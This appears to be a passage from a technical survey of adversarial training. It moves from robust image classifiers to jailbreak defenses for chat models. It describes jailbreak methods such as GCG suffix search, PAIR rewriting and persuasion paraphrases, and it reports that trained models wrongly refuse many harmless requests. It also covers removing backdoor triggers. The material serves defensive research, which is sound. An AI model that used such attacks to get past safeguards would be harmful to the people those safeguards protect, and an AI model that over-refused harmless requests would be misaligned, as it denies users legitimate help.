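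In 2021, researchers replaced the photographs with generated images. The generators were diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. RobustBench lists three results for WideResNet-28-10:

| Generated images in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million, 2021 | 87.33 | 60.73 |
| 100 million, 2021 | 87.50 | 63.38 |
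| 20 million from a better generator, 2023 | 92.44 | 67.31 |

Training with 20 million images from the better generator improved robustness more than training with 100 million from the older one, so image quality seems to matter more than quantity at this scale. The training settings also changed between the papers, so it is uncertain exactly how much of the difference came from the images.

Generated images help even when the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs, and RobustBench does not count them as extra data. A likely explanation is that a network trained for hundreds of passes has memorized the balls around its training images, and new samples force it to learn how to classify inputs between them. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on generated images only, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy, more than the previous record for networks also trained on real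 ones.

### Two scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts performance from the resources used. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks. They varied the network's size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether it included one million generated images. They took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each of 19 levels of compute C and fitted

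$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times C^{\,0.01}$$

Under this formula, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Raising 60% to 72% would take about 80 million times the compute. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that compute alone will probably not solve the problem. The best predictors of a network's accuracy were whether it trained on generated images, which loss it used and how many parameters it had. Among networks trained on generated images, the loss mattered less and size mattered more.

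Bartoldson and colleagues let the number of images grow with the compute. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and showed each image about once. Seven sets of images differed in quality, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator. Their sets ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters N and the number of images D:

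$$L(N,D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B'}{D^{0.23}} + E'$$

The last two constants depend on the quality of the images:

$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. A second formula converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

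$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, some of them repeats. At an FID of 1.65, the formula gives a loss of about 0.70 and an accuracy of about 74%, close to the measured 73.71%. Only 0.06 of that loss comes from the network's limited size and 0.08 from the limited number of images, while the remaining 0.56 is E′.

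Training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as many images takes a hundred times the compute, and would raise predicted accuracy by about 4 points. The 2023 formula gives 3.5 points for the same increase in compute, or 2 to 5 points allowing for the rounding of its exponent. The two groups therefore found similar gains from added compute, but the later group used its compute more efficiently because it was not limited to one million generated images.

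The scaling law also gives the best way to divide compute between network size and the number of training images. With good images, parameters and images should grow at about the same rate. With images from the worst generator, more of the compute should go to a larger network, because extra images add little. By this standard, the 2023 networks were too large for the number of images they were trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters using the same compute that an earlier group had used for one with 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

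### The predicted plateau and the images that fool people

With a perfect generator, E′ is 0.48, which converts to an accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as the limit no matter how much compute is used. For the best generator in their study, the limit is about 84%. They estimate that even with unlimited perfect images, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their record took a little over 10^21 operations.

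The 90% figure is a long extrapolation. No generator in the study had an FID below 1.65, and the straight line used to convert loss to accuracy was fitted to networks with accuracy far below 90%. An alternative formula fitted to the same kind of data has a loss floor of 0.52, which converts to 87% accuracy. The exponents also describe only one family of networks trained with one method, and a better method could change them.

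They then tested whether people could do better. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research group classified the attacked versions of these images without a time limit, and later the clean versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because too few of the four judges, three people and GPT-4, recognized the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. One attacked horse looks like a dog. Attacks on a robust network can sometimes change the content of a 32 by 32 pixel image within an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, although the limit is supposed to prevent this. Without the invalid images, the record network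 scores 79.49%.

The agreement between the two 90% figures means less than it appears to. The images are small and blurry, and people misclassified some of them even without the attack, so the attack probably accounts for only six or seven of the ten points they lost. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might succeed with them more often. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that all three judges were members of their team. The study shows that the right target for this benchmark is below 100%, but it doesn't establish how far below.

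### More data without adversarial training

More data might also make networks robust without any attacks in training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks, which used no knowledge of the model and had no ε limit, included geometric patterns laid over the picture, inserted objects, image corruptions and artistic renderings.

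Ten times as much training data lowered the success rate of these attacks by 3.2 points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4 points. The 3.2-point figure may partly reflect model size, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger and the fit does not separate the two effects. Data quality again mattered, as DINOv2, a family of models trained on a curated collection, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as much web data.

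We can infer little from these results about robustness inside the ε-ball, where the attacker searches for the worst perturbation with full knowledge of the network. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three networks on images with geometric patterns. The networks learned to ignore patterns of other shapes but not patterns in new colours, so even here the training examples determined which attacks they could resist.

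### Must robustness cost clean accuracy?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that making a model robust must sometimes reduce its accuracy. They constructed a problem with two classes, 1 and −1. One large feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and the wrong class otherwise. Many other, weaker features each have a mean of η times the class and a standard deviation of 1.

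With η = 0.03, the average of 10,000 weak features gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.06, in the units of the features, can shift every weak feature by 2η, so that their average gives the wrong class. The reliable feature is too large for the attacker to reverse. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both advantages. After the attack, an example of class 1 usually has a reliable feature of 1 and weak features that point to −1. A clean example of class −1 looks exactly the same when its reliable feature happens to be wrong. Clean accuracy requires the answer −1 for such inputs and robust accuracy requires 1. They make up only 5% of the clean examples but 95% of the attacked ones. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the reliable feature is right with probability p and the clean error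 is δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More data cannot raise this limit, because it holds for any classifier, however it was trained.

Photographs may not resemble this problem. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, measured the distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. Even the closest pair differs by about 0.21 in some colour value on a 0 to 1 scale, while two balls with ε = 0.031 can meet only if their centres are within 0.062 of each other. So some function classifies all these images correctly throughout their balls. This does not guarantee that a network can learn such a function from 50,000 examples, or that the function would also classify new images correctly.

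In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) pointed to a shortage of data as a cause of the tradeoff. They constructed a regression problem whose best solution is both accurate and robust, but training on perturbed examples still raised the error on clean data when there were few examples. Adding unlabeled examples removed the tradeoff.

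The leaderboard partly supports the data explanation for the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Both have risen since 2017, so the trade-off is not fixed. In 2017, PGD training lowered the wide CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by about 8 points. The WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained with 20 million generated images has clean accuracy only 2.3 points below that of an ordinarily trained network of the same shape. But the ordinary network was not trained on the generated images, which might have improved it too.

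A cost remains in nearly every comparison. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. All figures in the table are percentages, except for the gap in points, which covers only networks with a published ordinary result for exactly the same architecture:

| Averages for robust networks | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale | CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | ImageNet, ε = 4 |
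|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.49 | 66.61 | 73.12 |
| Robust accuracy | 53.44 | 32.12 | 46.69 |
| Clean accuracy of the ten most robust | 93.65 | 74.87 | 77.94 |
| Best ordinary network | 99.50 | 96.08 | 91.00 |
| Gap to the same architecture, in points | −7.92 | −13.96 | −8.52 |

The gap is largest on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, leaving only 500 images per class. We would expect this if scarce data cause much of the gap. One robust ImageNet network beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points, but Bunzel deliberately took the ordinary ImageNet figures from older training recipes, so this is weak evidence that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy.

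Mixing the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one can also recover some clean accuracy. Two CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench do this, and both reach about 95.2% clean accuracy, with 68.06% and 69.71% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the record network's, and their robust accuracy is at least 4 points lower.

### PGD training on ImageNet

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues made the first attempt to train against PGD on ImageNet, using 53 parallel workers, but their network had almost no white-box robustness. Xie and Yuille did much better a year later by dropping clean images from training. However, their attacker had to produce one particular wrong label out of 1,000, which is much harder than causing any error.

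Researchers have since settled on ε = 4 on a 0 to 255 scale and count any wrong label as a successful attack. The smaller limit makes defense easier, so current figures are not comparable with those from 2016 to 2019. Training also takes less compute, because a few attack steps can search the smaller range of perturbations.

Much of the recent progress came from newer architectures. In 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein proposed a PGD training scheme that works for both convolutional networks and transformers. Transformers cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Singh, Croce and Hein also replaced the first layer of both kinds of network, which processes each patch separately, with a short series of convolutions. This made the networks more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, which training had not included.

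Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong networks, all trained against PGD with only three steps. The first two are much larger than the others:

| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | PGD, 100 steps | Clean accuracy (%) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3 | 63.9 | 79.7 | 196.5 |
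| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1 | 61.7 | 78.8 | 197.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7 | 52.2 | 74.7 | 86.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 71.0 | 44.5 |

Larger networks do better on every measure, but ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation, so size is not the only difference. The test used 1,000 images, so the margin of error is about three points either way. The small gap between ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer, suggests that the choice between the two families matters little at this size.

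### Robust networks do not categorize as people do

The attacked horse looked like a dog to people, and the network classified it as one, which suggests that robust networks may classify images somewhat as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with pictures designed so that two robust networks would classify them differently. They chose two of the four networks and a target class for each, such as "lion" and "race car". A search procedure then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until each network assigned the picture to its own target class with high confidence. They made 1,008 such pictures and had 60 people choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

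People mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other nine predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while the four networks predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The low average is partly built into the test. The two networks always give opposite answers, so only one can agree with a person, and the average over all four has to be about 50%. The result does show that none of the four was closer to people than the others. If one had shared people's categories, it would have scored about 86% and the others less than half.

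The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation across these networks between accuracy under PGD and agreement with people.

This is compatible with the human study on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its prediction constant within a small ball around each training image. If an attack inside that ball changes the network's prediction, it sometimes changes how people classify the image too. The generated pictures lie far outside these balls, where the training loss does not directly constrain the boundary between a lion and a race car. A higher score at ε = 4 on a 0 to 255 scale therefore gives little reason to expect a boundary closer to the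 one people draw outside the balls.

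## Min-max training of language models

Since 2024, researchers have used the min-max formulation to make chatbots harder to misuse. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but prompts called jailbreaks can get around that training. In adversarial training, researchers generate jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them too. This has sharply reduced the success of known attacks on small open models, but the trained models also refuse many harmless requests.

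### What changes when the input is text

An image attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding, but a small step away from a token's embedding generally leads to a point that corresponds to no token. An attacker who needs real text therefore has to search through token sequences. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes.

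The allowed set has no agreed radius either. An ε-ball represents changes that leave an image's content intact, but a jailbreaker doesn't need to preserve anything. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) treats the attacker's search as unbounded, since any prompt that produces the harmful output counts as a success. It describes adversarial training in this setting as restricting what the model can output, rather than making its output change smoothly with the input.

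The goal is also different. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful reply ŷ and a refusal y. The attacker looks for the input in an allowed set 𝒩(x) that makes the harmful reply most likely:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'\in\mathcal{N}(x)} \log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x')$$

The trainer then minimizes a loss with three terms, where u is an ordinary request and v a good answer to it:

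$$\mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{toward}} + \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{away}}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(v\mid u)}_{\text{helpfulness}}\big]$$

The helpfulness term resembles the clean half of the 2016 ImageNet minibatch, but it is still needed here. Mądry and colleagues could drop the clean images because a low worst-case loss implies a low loss on clean images too. With language models, a low worst-case loss on harmful requests doesn't ensure a low loss on harmless ones, and a model that refuses everything does almost perfectly on the first two terms.

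Language models therefore need many ordinary examples. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues used seven ordinary examples for each harmful one, and found the same ratio in the code of R2D2, the main earlier method. The 2016 minibatch had one clean image for each adversarial image.

### Training on prompts found by discrete search

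Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) in 2024. In an experiment the year before, training on a fixed set of harmful prompts had little success. R2D2 instead keeps attacking the current model with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG uses gradients to shortlist token replacements, tries several hundred of them and keeps the best.

A full GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes per prompt on one A100, a data-centre GPU. R2D2 avoids starting over each time by keeping a pool of partly optimized prompts, an idea borrowed from "free" adversarial training:

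1. Start with a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with a harmful reply.
2. Draw eight of them and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Compute the toward and away losses on these prompts, and the helpfulness loss on ordinary conversations.
4. Update the model's parameters on the sum of the three.
5. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the prompts stay varied.

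R2D2 replaces the away term with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful reply. This term levels off by itself as p approaches 0. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the term by only about 0.01, but lowers log p by 4.6.

Training took 16 hours on eight A100s. Afterward, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. On MT-Bench, which scores conversational ability out of 10, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and a comparable ordinary model scored 6.5. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training may need several different attacks.

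### Perturbing embeddings inside a ball

Xhonneux and colleagues made the inner problem continuous again. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), gives every token embedding in the prompt its own perturbation and limits its Euclidean length to ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon} \log p_\theta\big(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

E(x) is the sequence of embeddings. The attack is PGD with ten signed steps, and ε is a fraction of the average embedding's size (7.5% for Zephyr-7B). The perturbed prompt usually does not correspond to any text, so the method relies on robustness in the ball carrying over to real prompts.

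The outer loss has the three terms above, with log p as the away term. That term has no lower limit and tended to dominate training, so Xhonneux and colleagues nearly switched it off below a cutoff, usually −5. They also tried R2D2's version of the term but could not find a model that was both robust and useful. The toward term also has a weakness, because the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely may not be the one that makes the refusal least likely. They left a separate attack on the refusal to future work because it would take extra computation.

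The table gives attack success and MT-Bench scores before and after CAT, with 40 harmful requests per attack:

| Model | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 5.76 → 4.64 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 8.14 → 7.39 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 6.74 → 5.81 |
| Zephyr, 7B | 75 → 5 | 87.5 → 10 | 7.28 → 5.51 |
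| Llama 2, 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 6.27 → 6.04 |

CAT worked well against GCG on every model but hardly helped against PAIR on two of them.

A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary examples. It compares the trained model on the attacked prompt with the original model p₀ on the clean one:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

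With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's is e², or about 7.4, times its original value. A larger h raises the loss again, so training is less likely to make the model refuse everything. On Phi-3-mini, GCG and PAIR never succeeded after CAPO training, and the model answered 90% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 65% after CAT. However, an attack with examples of compliance in the prompt still succeeded 17.5% of the time in the results of Xhonneux and colleagues, who claim complete robustness for this model.

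They count 165.6 million forward and backward passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for CAT, a ratio of about 708. The difference in cost is much smaller, perhaps because a GPU can try many candidate prompts in parallel. *MixAT* (2025), which compares several of these methods, estimates $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT on Zephyr-7B. The R2D2 pass count also assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, while *HarmBench* describes 500 updates with eight.

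### Perturbing hidden activations

In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the network's internal activations. Jermyn (2022) proposed this in *Latent Adversarial Training* for models that behave badly only in rare circumstances. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Nobody can find that prompt, but an attacker who can change the activations only has to find the internal change that the prompt would cause.

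An attacker who can change any activation can always force a bad output by writing it into the last layer. Jermyn therefore suggested barring the attacker from the last few layers and limiting both the size of the changes and the share of activations changed. He had no principled values for these limits and expected researchers to find them by experiment.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did this with a targeted attack. If f is the part of the network before the attacked layer and g the part after it, the inner problem is

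$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} \log p\big(\hat{y}\mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)$$

They ran PGD on four layers at once and changed only the activations at the prompt positions. Each layer had its own limit, which they chose by trying several values. The outer loss has toward and away terms, plus either a training loss on ordinary conversations or a penalty on the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's.

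For Llama 3 8B, they combined latent and embedding attacks, and also trained a control on the same refusals without any attack:

| Llama 3 8B | PAIR success (%) | GCG success (%) | Success when the attacker starts the reply (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training only | 14.3 | 3.9 | 13.5 | 63.9 |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 3.3 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 61.3 |

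Most of the improvement against GCG came from refusal training alone, so a comparison with the original model would overstate the effect of adding attacks to training. Adding them made the clearest difference against PAIR, where refusal training alone did worse than the original model. Xhonneux and colleagues had found almost no gain from training without attacks, but they used different models, data and losses.

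On Llama 2, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. The measured attack success rates may be too high because an automatic judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successful. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways to jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand.

Their experiments with backdoors test Jermyn's argument more directly. They took five models that someone else had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret trigger appeared, and tried to remove this behaviour without using the trigger. A reward model scored the safety of the answers. For one model, the average score with the trigger present was −6.95 at first, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after the same training with latent attacks. Without the trigger, the score was slightly lower with latent attacks (3.92) than without them (4.13). The attacks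 helped on all five models, which supports the idea that attacks inside the network can work without knowledge of the trigger.

### Mixing paraphrases with embedding attacks

The method MixAT first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then runs the embedding attack around the rewritten version. If ℛ(x) is the set of paraphrases, the allowed inputs are

$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{x'+\delta : x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\; \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

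Half the batches use paraphrases and half use the plain request. Training only on paraphrases can make the model worse at refusing direct requests. The outer loss is the same three-term loss as before.

*MixAT* tests each model with direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak, and counts a request as defended only if all of them fail. This is the rule AutoAttack uses for images. These are the results for Zephyr-7B, with the share of harmless requests answered on XSTest, a set of 250 prompts designed to detect over-refusal:

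| Training | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | At least one attack succeeds (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 5.0 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

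Training with embedding attacks alone or paraphrases alone leaves at least 70% of requests open to some attack, but applying one on top of the other leaves only 15%. How the two are combined matters less, since choosing one or the other for each batch leaves 22.5%, a difference of only three of the 40 requests.

As with images, the attacks have to be updated as the model changes during training. When the program generated all adversarial inputs in advance on the original model, the share of vulnerable requests doubled on both Zephyr and Llama 3 8B.

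Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT cost about $11. This was less than CAT only because MixAT used 300 updates instead of 760, as each update took about 50% longer. Adding GCG prompts to a tenth of the training mix raised the cost to $80.

### Refusing harmless requests

The usual benchmarks barely detect over-refusal. R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above ordinary Zephyr-7B's 60.3%. But MMLU is normally run without the chat template, the markers that format a prompt as a conversation, while the safety tests use it. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, R2D2 refused 308, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, and ordinary Zephyr refused none.

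R2D2 had partly learned to recognize the style of the training prompts, most of which are blunt commands. It refused to tell a story when commanded to, but told one when asked politely. It also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. This reliance on prompt style resembles label leaking on ImageNet.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. Each cell gives the figure for the original model, CAT and MixAT, in that order:

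| Model | At least one attack succeeds (%) | XSTest requests answered (%) | MT-Bench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0 / 82.5 / 25.0 | 98.0 / 48.4 / 40.0 | 73.3 / 65.7 / 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 / 92.5 / 15.0 | 99.2 / 52.4 / 40.4 | 85.3 / 71.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 / 82.5 / 7.5 | 98.8 / 42.0 / 47.2 | 85.4 / 72.4 / 70.3 |

*MixAT* claims the best tradeoff between robustness and usefulness, yet its models refuse more than half of these harmless requests, which few users would accept in a general assistant. Latent adversarial training has a similar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, but in *MixAT*'s tests the released version answered only 63.6% of XSTest.

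Training on paraphrases alone caused much less over-refusal on all four models, so the embedding attacks seem to cause most of the over-refusal. Perhaps a model that learns to refuse everything near a harmful request in embedding space also refuses harmless requests that share many words with the harmful one. CAT and MixAT store what the model learned in a small set of added weights, which a user can scale down after training to reduce over-refusal. On Zephyr, multiplying these weights by a factor between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

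### Whether continuous robustness carries over to real prompts

Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that robustness to embedding attacks carries over to GCG. The losses under the two attacks had a correlation of 0.99, but the models were all versions of Gemma, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that there were only four. Their stronger evidence is that GCG succeeded less often against all five models in the CAT table, although none of them had trained on GCG.

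The evidence is weaker for paraphrases, which can differ from the original request in every token and so lie far outside the ball around it. After CAT, at least one attack still succeeded on 70% to 92.5% of requests, depending on the model. PAIR results also vary widely between laboratories. On Zephyr, Xhonneux and colleagues measured 60% success against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, while *MixAT* reports 7.5% and 42.5%, which reverses the ranking.

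Little of the robustness carried over in text classifiers either. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* trained a film review classifier with PGD on its embeddings. The classifier's accuracy under a word-replacement attack was 19.9%, compared with 17.8% after ordinary training. Rescaling the ordinary classifier's scores to make it overconfident, without further training, raised its accuracy under the same attack to 54.4%. This gain was due to gradient masking, and most of it disappeared when the attacker scaled the scores back.

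CAT passes one check for gradient masking, since the embedding attack broke every model when Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit ε. The other usual check, whether attacks without gradients do better than gradient attacks, is harder to apply to text. Paraphrase attacks beat GCG against R2D2 by 65 points, but they search a different set of prompts, so the gap may show only that R2D2 is robust to little besides suffixes.

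Training on one-step attacks may also be less risky for language models than for image models. CAPO with a single attack step lowered GCG success on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, and showed no sign of catastrophic overfitting. But the test used only GCG, so another attack might still reveal overfitting.

Work from 2026 keeps the embedding attack and changes other parts of the procedure. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) trains on the same kinds of data as CAT and tries each jailbreak prompt five times. Repeated tries matter because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. On a MixAT model, increasing this randomness hardly changed the average success rate but raised the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten tries.

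*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell et al., 2026) adds a second worst case, over how the training examples are weighted. Its method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the examples with the highest adversarial loss while keeping the weights close to equal. But reweighting cannot add kinds of prompts that the training set lacks, and training on embeddings has been weakest against unfamiliar paraphrases.
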